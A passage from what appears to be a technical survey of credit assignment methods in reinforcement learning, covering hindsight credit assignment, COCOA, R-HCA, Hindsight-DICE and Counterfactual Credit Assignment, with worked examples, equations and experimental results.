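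A second problem is that the baseline should have no effect on SAFE's updates. Huang presents SAFE as a deterministic policy gradient method, which improves the policy by following the slope of Q with respect to the agent's own action. The baseline does not depend on that action, so its slope is zero. The theory therefore doesn't explain why SAFE would learn better than the same method without a baseline.

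The reported results are nonetheless strong. On a simulated highway with oncoming traffic, the share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Cars and obstacles | SAFE | COMA | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.9% | 85.9% | 77.0% | 4.8% |
| 3 and 2 | 6.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 75.9% |
| 5 and 2 | 8.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 7 and 2 | 9.1% | 42.3% | 29.3% | 50.0% |

QMIX learns a value for each agent and combines these into a value for the team. The table provides little evidence about the baselines, because SAFE could steer freely while the methods Huang classes as discrete chose among five coarse manoeuvres, such as changing lanes. Huang attributes COMA's lower collision rate with seven cars to randomness rather than better driving.

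A fairer test, with three cars and two obstacles, compared SAFE with alternatives that could also steer freely. SAFE did better than a version whose default was always straight ahead, a continuous version of COMA, and a central critic with no counterfactual baseline. But it also did better with one sampled default than with an average over 30 to 100. Averaging should make the baseline less noisy, so this result is hard to explain if SAFE works by estimating the agent's average performance. With only three runs per method, the advantage of a single sample may also be due to chance.

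## Hindsight credit assignment: how likely was the action, given the outcome

The baselines and critics described so far all compare a return with a prediction of it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed that the learner instead estimate, after an episode, how likely the agent was to have taken a particular action, given what happened later. If the outcome doesn't change that probability, the action made no difference to the outcome and gets no credit for it. In the weather example, a sunny day doesn't change the probability that the agent chose A rather than B.

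### The hindsight ratio

The hindsight distribution h(a|s,y) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. We can write the probability that both things happen, a and then y, in two ways:

h(a|s,y) · P(y|s) = P(y|s,a) · π(a|s)

Dividing both sides by π(a|s) · P(y|s) gives Bayes' rule in the form that the method uses:

h(a|s,y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s,a) / P(y|s)

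The left side is the hindsight ratio. The right side is how many times as likely the agent is to reach y after action a as after the policy's usual mix of actions. A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant to reaching y, 2 means it doubled the chance, and 0 means y never follows a.

The left side is usually easier to learn than the right, because estimating P(y|s,a) requires a model of the environment that covers every possible later state, whereas h is a distribution over only the few actions available in s.

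### Weighting later rewards by relevance

The action value Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the rewards of later states, each weighted by the probability of reaching that state after a. An agent that follows its policy reaches those states with probability P(y|s) instead. Multiplying by the hindsight ratio corrects for the difference:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ Σ γ^k · h(a|s, s(t+k)) / π(a|s) · r(t+k) ], summed over k = 1, 2, …

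The average runs over all episodes that pass through s, including those in which the agent took some other action. A single episode therefore provides an estimate for every action, and the policy update sums ∇π(a|s) times this estimate over all of them. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage:

A(s,a) = r(s,a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σ γ^k · (h(a|s, s(t+k)) / π(a|s) − 1) · r(t+k) ]

where r̄(s) is the policy's average immediate reward in s. A later reward with a ratio of 1 has a weight of zero, so it drops out.

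In the weather example, suppose the reward of 1 or 0 for the action arrives immediately and the reward of 10 or 0 for the weather arrives in the next state. Knowing the weather leaves the probability of A at 0.5, so the ratio is 1 for both actions. Whichever action the agent took, the estimates are 11 for A and 10 for B on a sunny day, and 1 and 0 on a rainy day. The gradient of the action's probability is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, so the update is 0.25 × 11 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.25 in the sun and 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.25 in the rain. The update equals the true gradient in both cases, so it has no variance.

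The estimator removes a reward if the action was irrelevant to it, whether the luck in that reward came from the environment, a teammate or the agent's own later choices. It keeps the effects of chance on rewards for which the action did matter. The estimator is unbiased as long as h and the immediate rewards are exact.

The state-conditional form also requires the luck to arrive after the immediate reward. If the agent receives only the total of 11, 1, 10 or 0, as in the original version of the example, all the luck is in the immediate reward. The learner then needs a model that predicts 6 for A and 5 for B, which is an ordinary learned Q.

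### Conditioning on the return

The later state may be an image with thousands of pixels, while the return is a single number. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore also derived a form in which h(a|s,G) is the probability that the agent took a, given the return G that followed. Bayes' rule works as before, and this time they use it to rewrite V:

V(s) = E[ G · π(a|s) / h(a|s,G) ], averaged over returns that follow action a

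Subtracting this from Q(s,a), the average of G after action a, gives

A(s,a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,G)) · G ]

The factor in front of G is positive if the action made the return more likely than the policy's usual choice would have, negative if it made the return less likely, and zero if it made no difference. The learner multiplies the return by the score, as in REINFORCE, and also by this factor. It needs neither a value function nor a reward model.

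This form eliminates the variance in the coin bet. An agent that bets heads 90% of the time wins half of its bets on either side, so the probability that it bet heads, given that it won, is still 0.9. The factor is 1 − 0.9/0.9 = 0 and the agent makes no update, which is correct because neither bet is better. The best baseline that depended on the coin still left a variance of 0.032.

It fails in the weather example. The formula for V averages only over returns that follow a, so each return the policy can produce must also be possible after a. In the weather example, 11 and 1 follow only A, and 10 and 0 follow only B. Each return reveals the action, h is 1, and the factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 every time:

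| Action | Weather | Return | Update, state form | Signal, return form | Update, return form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sun | 11 | +0.25 | 5.5 | +2.75 |
| A | rain | 1 | +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| B | sun | 10 | +0.25 | 5 | −2.5 |
| B | rain | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The return form's updates average 0.125, half the true gradient. The error depends on the policy, and it can reverse the update's direction, which is more harmful than shortening the step. If the agent chooses A 90% of the time, the factor is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The average update is then −0.351, while the true gradient is +0.09, so the agent moves towards the worse action. The average update is zero when the agent chooses A about 55% of the time, so the policy would settle there.

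Harutyunyan and colleagues sorted returns into bins, 3 in one task and 10 in the others, and found that this form was sensitive to the number of bins. Coarse bins would not help here. If returns of 10 and 11 share one bin and returns of 0 and 1 share another, the bin carries no information about the action, so every signal is zero and the agent learns nothing. Finer bins would bring back the bias.

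### Training the hindsight distribution

Learning h is an ordinary classification problem. In the state-conditional form, the learner runs the policy for an episode and pairs each step i with every later step j. For each pair, the classifier receives the states s(i) and s(j) and predicts the action taken at step i. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is large when the classifier gives the true action a low probability. The learner also fits r(s,a), and V if episodes are to be cut short, before it updates the policy.

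The probability of an action given a later state y depends on the number of steps between them. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the learner can ignore the exact delay and use the probability given that the agent reached y at some later time, provided that the discount factor weights the possible delays. For the return-conditional form, the classifier receives s(i) and the return from step i onwards.

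Any error in h biases the update. In the weather example with separate rewards, if the classifier estimates the probability of A after sun as 0.45 instead of 0.50, the ratios become 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, and the update on sunny days changes from +0.25 to −0.25. The average over sunny and rainy days is then zero, so an error of five percentage points, which would look small in most classification tasks, removes the whole learning signal.

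### The Shortcut, Delayed Effect and Ambiguous Bandit tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small tasks against an ordinary policy gradient with a value baseline. They averaged results over 100 runs per setting and trained h alongside the policy.

In Shortcut, the agent walks along a chain of states towards a goal worth 1 and pays a penalty of 1 at every step. In each state, one action jumps straight to the goal and the other moves one state along the chain, with a 10% chance of jumping to the goal anyway. On a chain of length five, the state-conditional form was faster than the ordinary policy gradient at learning to take the shortcut, because episodes on the long path also provide evidence about the shortcut. An agent that jumped to the goal could not have visited the next state in the chain, so the shortcut's ratio for that state is 0 and the penalty there does not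 count against it. Harutyunyan and colleagues also estimated the shortcut's advantage from 1,000 episodes under fixed policies. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the ordinary estimate was poor and the hindsight estimates were larger and more accurate.

In Delayed Effect, the consequences of the agent's choice are hidden until the end. The agent makes one decision, passes through a series of states that look the same after either action, and ends with a reward or a penalty. Without noise, a critic with a three-step horizon failed because the intermediate states were the same on both paths. With full returns and noisy rewards along the way (standard deviation 2), the ordinary policy gradient could learn, but the noise hurt its performance. The state-conditional form was the most robust as the noise increased. The return-conditional form did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient,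 since the return contains all the noise and h has to learn to account for it.

State-conditional hindsight also worked when the critic looked only three steps ahead. This is surprising because the middle states look identical, so an exact h would give a ratio of 1 there and provide no information about the choice. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that h was not exact. It adapts to the agent's recent actions faster than the policy does, so while the agent favours the bad action, h gives that action an even higher probability than the policy does. The middle states have a negative value at that stage, and combined with the higher probability, this pushes the policy away from the bad action. The effect persisted across learning rates and starting points, but it comes from the order in which the parts learn, and the theory does not guarantee it.

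The Ambiguous Bandit has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes leads to the other's, and the states give noisy rewards averaging 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both forms did better than the ordinary policy gradient when the agent could see which state it had reached. When it couldn't, the state-conditional form had nothing useful to condition on and failed, while the return-conditional form still did better. Because the noise is Gaussian, any return can follow either action, and this satisfies the condition that fails in the weather example.

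### A classifier that lags behind the policy

The hindsight distribution changes whenever the policy does. If a later state is irrelevant to an action, h should equal the policy's current probability for that action. If the agent in the weather example has just moved from choosing A 45% of the time to 50%, a classifier that still outputs 45% makes the same error that cancelled the gradient above. With positive rewards, a lagging classifier pushes the policy back towards its earlier action probabilities.

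Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found this problem in an independent test of the state-conditional form. He made Shortcut and Delayed Effect harder by adding states and actions, and built a third task, Tabular Pong, that requires sequences of correct actions. The learned h did not keep up well with the changing policy. With the exact h, the method clearly outperformed ordinary credit assignment on every task, so the problem was in estimating h rather than in the idea itself.

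Training the classifier on more data did not reliably help, because episodes from a different policy have a different hindsight distribution and could make it worse. This rules out much of the benefit of storing old episodes. A better remedy, which Alipov and colleagues had proposed in 2021, is to give the classifier the current policy as a starting point, so that it has to learn only how the outcome changes each action's probability. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, describe one version with a learned gate between 0 and 1:

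h(a|s,u) = softmax( g · f(s,u) + (1 − g) · log π(a|s) )

Here u is the later outcome, f is the network's own prediction, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. When the gate g is 0, h equals the current policy, so every ratio is 1. Schubert's experiments support using a policy prior.

### Unstable ratios and Hindsight-DICE

The return-conditional form is also sensitive to small errors in h when h is small, because it divides by h. Suppose an agent takes an action half of the time and the classifier estimates the action's probability given the return as 0.01. The factor 1 − π/h is then 1 − 0.5/0.01 = −49. An estimate of 0.02 would make the factor −24, so a change of only 0.01 in the estimate roughly halves the update.

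Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, combined the return-conditional form with PPO and found that π/h varied greatly during training. Performance was poor and differed widely between runs. Limiting π/h to between 0 and 1 made training steadier, but the agent still settled on a mediocre policy. The limit also prevents 1 − π/h from being negative, so an action that made a good return less likely gets zero credit instead of negative credit.

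Their remedy estimates the ratio without dividing by h. It comes from off-policy evaluation, where researchers use data from one policy to judge another. A network φ(s,a,G) is trained to minimise

½ · (average of φ² over hindsight samples) − (average of φ over policy samples)

For the hindsight samples, the learner takes states and returns from real episodes and draws the action from h. For the policy samples, it takes the state and action from the policy and draws the return uniformly from all possible returns. A combination of state, action and return with probability q among the hindsight samples and p among the policy samples contributes ½qφ² − pφ to the total. The derivative is qφ − p, so the minimum is at φ = p/q. Since π is a factor of p and h is a factor of q, φ is proportional to π/h. But q also includes the probability of the return in that state, so the learner trains a third network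 to predict returns and multiplies φ by that probability, which leaves π/h.

Velu and colleagues demonstrate the method in a grid world where the agent gains reward from diamonds, loses it in fires, and is given only the total at the end. Hindsight-DICE reached the maximum reward quickly and reliably, but plain PPO and both versions with direct ratios did not. Velu and colleagues report large gains in final reward and speed over these baselines on three benchmark tasks.

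They also cap φ, at 1 in the main experiments, and report similar results with other caps. If the return predictor outputs probabilities, a cap of 1 keeps the estimated π/h at or below 1, just as direct clipping does. The cap alone can't explain the improvement, since clipping the direct ratio worked much worse. However, it probably biases the estimate for actions that made a return less likely.

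A stable ratio also doesn't correct for the missing returns in the weather example. There, π/h is exactly 0.5 in all four cases, but the gradient is still half of what it should be.

### When later states reveal the action

The state-conditional form has a similar problem. Suppose the state after the decision records the agent's action as well as the weather. An accurate classifier then identifies the action every time, so the ratio is 2 for the action taken and 0 for the other. The sunny day's 10 therefore counts as 20 for whichever action the agent chose. The four updates become +5.25, +0.25, −4.75 and +0.25. They still average 0.25, but their variance is 12.5, twice that of REINFORCE with V subtracted.

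Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of the state-conditional estimator is identical to REINFORCE without a baseline. Few environments meet this condition exactly, but many come close, because an agent needs a detailed view of its surroundings to act well, and almost every action leaves some trace in a detailed enough view. For example, a robot that took one extra step early on will see a slightly different camera image an hour later. The classifier can use this difference to identify the step, which then gets credit for every reward that follows.

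Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward or on whatever produced it, and leaves out the rest of the state. They define a rewarding outcome u and a contribution coefficient

w(s,a,u) = h(a|s,u) / π(a|s) − 1

which is positive if the action makes u more likely and zero if it makes no difference. The gradient estimate at each step is

∇log π(a(t)|s(t)) · r(t) + Σ_a ∇π(a|s(t)) · Σ w(s(t), a, u(t+k)) · r(t+k), with the last sum over k = 1, 2, …

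The estimator handles the immediate reward as REINFORCE does, which avoids the need for a reward model, and weights each later reward by its coefficient. With exact coefficients, the estimator is unbiased if the earlier state and action give no further information about the reward once u is known. Both the full state and the reward itself meet this condition when used as u.

Less detail in u means less variance, which Meulemans and colleagues proved for a single decision followed by a single reward at the end. REINFORCE has the highest variance, conditioning on the state can only lower it, and conditioning on the reward gives the lowest. Each estimator is the average of the previous one over the omitted detail, and averaging cannot add variance. In the weather example with the more detailed state, the reward of 10 is equally likely after A and B, so its coefficient is zero and the coin again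 has no effect on the estimate.

Suppose an agent can reach a treasure in any of a hundred slightly different states. Conditioning on the reward makes all hundred more likely, whereas conditioning on the state makes the one the agent happened to reach more likely at the expense of the other 99, even though they all contain the treasure.

To check the result beyond this simple case, Meulemans and colleagues built a tree-shaped environment in which they could control how often different actions led to the same state. When different actions never led to the same state, state-conditional hindsight had variance as high as REINFORCE's. Its variance fell as actions overlapped in this way more often. Splitting each reward value into more separate outcomes raised COCOA's variance towards the state-conditional level.

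### COCOA's experiments

The main test was a one-dimensional version of Key-to-Door, a task that Mesnard and colleagues used for the baselines described in the next section. The agent can pick up a key on the first step. It then collects apples of random value as it walks, and at the end it can open a door to a treasure if it has the key. The apples' value is luck that doesn't depend on the key, and longer walks have more apples.

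Meulemans and colleagues first gave every method its exact coefficients or values, on a task with 100 steps between the key and the door. COCOA conditioned on rewards solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a critic with a perfect Q. The state- and return-conditional forms were barely better than REINFORCE, and none of the three learned to pick up the key consistently. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so the state-conditional form credited the choice of whether to pick it up for every apple. The return-conditional form was biased even with the exact h.

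When the methods had to learn these quantities with neural networks, COCOA still learned fastest. The critic lost much of its advantage because it had to learn the total of all future rewards, including apples, while COCOA only had to learn that the key is unrelated to the apples.

The variance measurements support this explanation. Because the environment is small, Meulemans and colleagues could compute the true gradient and compare each method's estimates with it on the same episodes. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio for the key decision alone. This ratio is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the mean squared error of the estimate. COCOA had the highest ratio, with low bias and low variance. Its variance was well below that of TrajCV, an advanced baseline method that also subtracts estimated advantages for later steps. As the door moved further away, the ratio for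 all the other methods fell roughly in inverse proportion to the distance, while COCOA's stayed about the same. COCOA remained ahead even when the experimenters made its coefficients considerably less accurate.

The apples are environmental luck. A second task tested luck from the agent's own later choices. The agent faced a series of unrelated decisions and received the reward for each only after it had moved on to others. COCOA outperformed all the alternatives. Its learned coefficients linked each reward to decisions of the same type, whereas the state-conditional form mixed up the types.

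However, h can be very hard to learn when it is conditioned on the reward alone. Suppose there are 100 apples, each worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the treasure is also worth 1. The agent takes the key half the time. It can expect 51 rewards of 1 with the key and 50 without, so the exact hindsight probability of the key after a reward of 1 is 50.5%. The key gets credit only if the classifier can distinguish 50.5% from 50%. Reward-conditional COCOA performed noticeably worse in an experiment where the treasure had the same value as some of the apples.

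A second version of COCOA avoids this by training a network to predict rewards from states and actions, then using the network's last hidden layer as u. An apple and a treasure then have different values of u even when they are worth the same. This version continued to perform well. Neither version solves the opposite problem, in which every state has its own reward value, as can happen with continuous rewards, so the reward carries as much information as the state. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as slightly noisy, which lowers the variance but introduces some bias.

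### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA filters only later rewards, so each step's own reward enters the update in full through the REINFORCE term. Ramesh and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a 50-step task in which the first step decides whether the agent gains or loses 0.02 at the end. At every step before the last, the agent receives +0.12 or −0.08 at random. Over a whole episode, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7, 35 times the reward at stake. Because of it, COCOA learned slowly even with the exact h.

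Their method, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well. For a single decision, the result is the REINFORCE update averaged over the actions that could have produced the observed reward, so its variance is never higher than COCOA's. The same holds when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. But COCOA can have lower variance if immediate and later rewards tend to offset each other.

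They measured the effect on a single choice between two actions whose rewards average +0.5 and −0.5 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. The difference between the actions and the amount of luck are the same as in the weather example. These are the variances over 1,000 samples, with the exact h:

| Probability of the better action | COCOA (here the same as REINFORCE) | R-HCA |
|---|---|---|
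| 0.5 | 5.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 0.01 |

In the weather example with a single total reward, R-HCA would not help, because the action can be inferred from any of the four totals. With Gaussian noise, every reward is possible after either action, so a single reward is very weak evidence of which action the agent took. The benefit of hindsight therefore depends on the form of the luck as well as its size.

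### Compared with an ordinary critic

Most of the tasks above were designed to be difficult for ordinary methods. Ramesh and colleagues also looked for where hindsight stops being worthwhile. In their Planned Catch task, a fruit falls through a grid of 40 rows and the agent moves a paddle to catch it, receiving a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and random rewards arrive throughout. They learned h along with the policy and compared R-HCA and COCOA with an actor-critic using generalized advantage estimation at λ = 0.8, over 10 runs per setting.

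When the random rewards were ±1.5 and the paddle froze after 4 steps, the actor-critic failed almost completely, while R-HCA performed well. With the same noise but a paddle that could move until the end, the actor-critic was competitive. When the random rewards were only ±0.5, the actor-critic was the best method at nearly every freezing time. R-HCA's results hardly changed between settings.

The actor-critic did better on two standard benchmarks where feedback follows quickly. It learned slightly faster than R-HCA and COCOA at balancing a pole on a cart, though all three came close to the best possible score. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the hindsight methods were far behind. The reward combines speed, tilt and leg contact in one number, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that h could not identify the responsible action from that number. Conditioning on states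 instead of rewards sped up early learning, but the score levelled off at about the same value.

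## Learned hindsight baselines that exclude the agent's own action

Hindsight credit assignment multiplies rewards by the estimated probability of each action, so errors in the estimate directly affect the update. Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), by Mesnard and colleagues, returns to subtracting a baseline and trains a network to work out which later events the baseline can safely use.

Their example of Alice, whose soccer team won because of her strong teammate Megan, shows what such a baseline should do. Alice sees how well Megan plays during the game, and because Alice's own actions didn't affect Megan's skill, she can include it in the baseline afterwards. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the baseline for a game alongside Megan is close to 1, so subtracting it from the return for a win leaves a signal close to zero.

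The input-dependent baselines described earlier do the same for outside events such as job arrivals, but a person must pick out those events and know that the agent's action cannot affect them. Alice has only her own record of the game, which mixes evidence about Megan with the effects of Alice's own play.

### Correcting a baseline that reveals the action

Let the hindsight feature φ be any summary of what happened after the action, and let V(s,φ) be the expected return given the state s and φ. If φ contains information about the action, subtracting V(s,φ) from the return also removes part of the action's effect. In the extreme case, φ includes every later reward, so V(s,φ) equals the return and the difference is always zero. For this reason, *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) requires φ to be unrelated to the agent's actions. *Value-driven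 Hindsight Modelling* (2020) avoids the problem by using hindsight only to help train an ordinary value function.

Mesnard and colleagues first derived a correction that allows almost any φ. They call the result the future-conditional policy gradient, and its signal is

G − [π(a|s) / h(a|s,φ)] · V(s,φ)

Here h(a|s,φ) is the probability that the agent took action a, given s and φ, so the fraction is the hindsight ratio turned upside down. Among episodes with the same s and φ, action a occurs with probability h(a|s,φ). The baseline's average contribution is therefore

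Σ_a h(a|s,φ) · ∇log π(a|s) · [π(a|s) / h(a|s,φ)] · V(s,φ) = V(s,φ) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = 0

The proof requires h to be above zero for every action the policy might take, so φ must never rule out any of those actions.

The return-conditional method of Harutyunyan and colleagues is the special case in which φ is the return G. V(s,G) is then G, and the signal becomes (1 − π/h)·G. The method fails in the weather example because each of the four returns rules out one of the two actions.

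Even when the correction is valid, it can be expensive. Suppose that φ consists of the weather and a clue, such as a trace in a later camera image, that identifies the action correctly 75% of the time. With even odds between A and B, the weather example gives:

| Hindsight feature φ | Ratio correction | Average update (true gradient 0.25) | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, only V(s) | not needed | 0.25 | 6.25 |
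| weather | not needed | 0.25 | 0 |
| weather and clue | no | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| weather and clue | yes | 0.25 | 4.63 |
| full return | no | 0 | 0 |

The clue removes a quarter of the gradient unless the correction is applied. The correction makes the average right again, but it also brings back most of the variance that accounting for the weather had removed. If the clue were right 90% of the time, the corrected update would have a variance of about 25, four times that of the ordinary baseline. Mesnard and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the future-conditional estimator has lower variance than the usual one.

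### A feature that carries no information about the action

The remedy is to keep the weather and discard the clue. If φ is independent of the action given the state, h(a|s,φ) equals π(a|s), the ratio is 1, and the signal simplifies to

G − V(s,φ)

CCA uses this estimator. It is unbiased under the independence condition even if V(s,φ) is inaccurate, as with a state baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the same condition for language models, where the baseline may be random as long as it is independent of the response given the prompt.

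The learner doesn't have to observe the weather to satisfy this condition. A feature that records only whether the return was at least 10 identifies the weather perfectly and contains no information about the action. The baseline is then 10.5 or 0.5, and the signals are the true advantages, +0.5 and −0.5. Sorting returns into the same two groups left no learning signal in the return-conditional method, because hindsight credit assignment uses the information φ contains about the action, whereas CCA requires φ to contain none.

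The condition covers only the action the learner is currently crediting. The feature can include outside events, teammates' behaviour and the agent's own later choices, as long as none of them depends on that action.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a version that updates all actions at once, using a critic Q(s,φ,a) in place of the sampled return. With exact values, this version is noisier than one using Q(s,a), which already averages over all luck. But Q(s,φ,a) may be easier to learn, because returns vary less once φ is known. They left this version for later work and used the sampled return in all their experiments.

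### How the feature is trained

CCA has four parts:

- The agent network summarises past observations as a state s and outputs the policy.
- The hindsight network reads the rest of the episode and outputs φ for each step. Mesnard and colleagues tried a recurrent network that reads the episode backwards and an attention network.
- The value network estimates V(s,φ).
- The action predictor estimates h(a|s,φ), the probability of each action given the state and the feature.

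Each part has its own job in training, and the losses that the learner minimises are as follows:

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | (G − V(s,φ))² | makes φ predict the return |
| Predictor | −log h(a\|s,φ) | finds any trace of the action in φ |
| Independence | Σ_b π(b\|s) · [log π(b\|s) − log h(b\|s,φ)] | removes that trace from φ |
| Policy | −log π(a\|s) · (G − V(s,φ)) | improves the policy, with the signal held fixed |

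The independence loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictor's output distribution is from the policy. It is zero only when the two match, which means φ has not helped predict the action. The learner holds the predictor fixed while minimising this loss. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the predictor ignore φ, which would leave information about the action in φ.

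Because the return depends partly on the action, a feature that reveals the action lowers the value loss but raises the independence loss. Mesnard and colleagues allow a small amount of dependence because exact independence is hard to achieve.

CCA also gives its predictor a policy prior, like the one Schubert's experiments later supported for hindsight credit assignment. Predictor errors do less direct damage in CCA than in hindsight credit assignment, because CCA never multiplies the return by the predictor's output. But if the predictor is too weak to recover the action from φ, the independence loss will be low while the baseline is still biased, and nothing else in training would expose the error.

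### Inferring the luck and changing the action

The name of the method comes from causality theory, where a counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers compute it with a structural causal model, which expresses the outcome as a fixed function of the state, the action and a set of random inputs that the action does not affect. The computation has three steps:

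1. Infer the random inputs from what happened. After a return of 11 for action A, the weather must have been sunny.
2. Change the action from A to B and leave the random inputs alone.
3. Predict the new outcome, which is 10.

An ordinary Q(s,B) is 5, the average over sunny and rainy days. The counterfactual return of 10 applies to this particular day.

Computing a counterfactual return normally requires a model of the environment. CCA avoids this by discarding everything in the episode except φ. Mesnard and colleagues proved that if φ is independent of the action, Q(s,φ,b) equals the expected counterfactual return for action b, given the information φ contains about luck. The proof also assumes that the independence comes from the causal structure rather than a numerical coincidence.

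Data alone often can't determine the true counterfactual. Mesnard and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a player bets on a fair coin. In one model, the player wins if the bet matches the coin. In another, the bet has no effect and the player wins whenever the coin lands heads. In both models, either bet wins half of the time, so a learner that sees only bets and results can't tell the models apart. Yet changing a winning bet would have caused a loss in the first model and made no difference in the second.

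They argue that this ambiguity is harmless for learning, because the estimated effect of the action has the same average under either model. Only the variance differs, so a learner may as well use the model with the lower variance. In their medical example, two thirds of patients recover with a drug and one third without it. One model assumes that a third of patients always recover, a third never do, and a third recover only with the drug. The other assumes that the drug cures two thirds of patients and prevents the remaining third from recovering. Both models fit the recovery rates and give an average benefit of 1/3, but the mean square of the estimated benefit is 1/6 under the first and 1 under the second.

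### Lower variance in the signal, not always in the gradient

Mesnard and colleagues proved that using exogenous information never raises the signal's mean square, and this guarantee covers any φ that is independent of the action. The signal's mean square equals the return's mean square minus the value function's. A value function that uses more information varies more, so it leaves a smaller remainder. Their appendix reverses this last inequality, but the conclusion is correct.

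The update multiplies the signal by the score, however, and the coin bet showed that the gradient's variance can almost triple while the signal's mean square falls. For a single step, the same appendix gives the variance that a noisy signal adds, compared with using the exact advantage:

extra variance = E[score² · Var(signal | s, a)]

Noise therefore does the most harm after rare actions, which have large scores. Mesnard and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra variance that depends only on the signal's variance. They call the bound loose, and lowering it does not guarantee that the extra variance falls.

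Researchers sometimes assume that this difficulty doesn't arise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) includes a lemma in which the gradient's variance equals the average squared score times the variance of the signal, assuming that the score and the estimated value are uncorrelated. For the coin bet, this formula would predict that conditioning the baseline on the coin lowers the gradient's variance from 0.09 to 0.03, but the variance actually rises to 0.26.

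### The bandit with feedback

The first experiment used a one-step task to test whether the hindsight network could separate luck from the action. The agent sees a number C between −10 and 10 and picks a number A in the same range. Its reward is −(C − A)² plus random noise, so the best choice is A = C. After acting, it receives a feedback vector that is the sum of a random vector for C, a random vector for A and a third random vector multiplied by the noise.

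The hindsight network can combine the entries of this vector in different ways. In a simplified two-action version, Mesnard and colleagues show that one combination recovers the noise alone, which makes a good baseline. Another recovers the noise plus the reward for the action. This second combination predicts the return better, but subtracting it from the return leaves a learning signal with no information about the action. They compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes every outcome to chance.

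Over six runs per setting, the ordinary policy gradient did far worse as the noise increased, while CCA was largely unaffected. CCA's performance declined at very low noise because a little information about the action still leaked into φ. The baseline therefore removed part of the reward the agent had earned, when there was hardly any luck to remove. When Mesnard and colleagues reduced the weight of the independence loss, more information leaked and performance collapsed.

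They also replaced the noise with other agents, each solving its own copy of the task, and all the agents shared the total reward. This is close to Alice's situation. CCA learned faster than the ordinary policy gradient and performed better in the end, but it never found the best policy.

### Key-to-Door and task interleaving

Key-to-Door takes place here in a grid of three rooms, and the agent sees only part of the grid. The first room contains a key, the second contains 10 apples, and the third contains a door that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that has the key. Meulemans and colleagues later reduced the task to one dimension.

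In the high-variance version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10. An agent that picks up every apple but never the key earns 10 or 100, so its value function at the start is 55. If it does take the key and open the door, the signal for the key is +46 in a lucky episode and −44 in an unlucky one. If it leaves the key, the signal is +45 or −45. The better action is much harder to notice here than in the weather example. The agent would need about 8,100 episodes to reduce the standard error of its average return to 0.5, half the value of the key. A baseline that uses the value of an apple in the current episode gives +1 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it in both lucky and unlucky episodes.

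Mesnard and colleagues compared CCA with an ordinary actor-critic and both forms of hindsight credit assignment, and reported medians over 10 runs. The actor-critic needed around 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. CCA solved the task quickly and consistently, and outperformed both hindsight methods. In the version with attention, the hindsight network gave the most weight to the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, where the value of the apples becomes visible, and very little to the opening of the door. This pattern is expected if the learned feature captures the luck and leaves out the effect of the key.

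In the low-variance version, every apple is worth 1. The actor-critic solved this version perfectly, and CCA matched it, without the loss seen in the low-noise bandit. Both hindsight methods struggled to collect the apples and open the door. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned hindsight classifier caused this.

The last task mixes several problems in one episode. In a query room, the agent chooses between two coloured squares, one of which is correct. It receives the reward later in a separate answer room, usually after visiting rooms from other problems. The order of the rooms changes between episodes. The rewards for the six problems are 80, 4, 100, 6, 2 and 10. The two problems with the largest rewards are easy, while the other four are hard because their rewards are small compared with the variation in the rest of the return.

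| Method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | solved within 500 million steps | solved within 500 million steps |
| Actor-critic | solved | not solved after 2 billion steps |
| Hindsight credit assignment, both forms | not reported | almost no learning |

The results in the first two rows held with two, four and six problems per episode. Most of the variation here comes from which problems appear and from the agent's own choices in them, so CCA can evidently remove more than environmental luck. The hindsight network needed information from far into the future. When the experimenters cut episodes into shorter pieces, CCA had more trouble with the hard problems. Training the network through only a short window at a time made little difference, as long as its input still covered the whole episode.

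*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites these experiments as evidence of great improvements in tasks with delayed effects. The improvements are large, but Mesnard and colleagues built or modified all the environments to make luck a problem, and they leave more complex environments to future research.

### Posterior value functions

The independence condition can force CCA to discard useful evidence. Suppose the learner in the weather example observes the weather through a sensor that works only after action A. A feature containing the sensor's reading would reveal the action, because a blank reading means the action was B. CCA would have to leave out the reading, so its baseline could not account for the weather.

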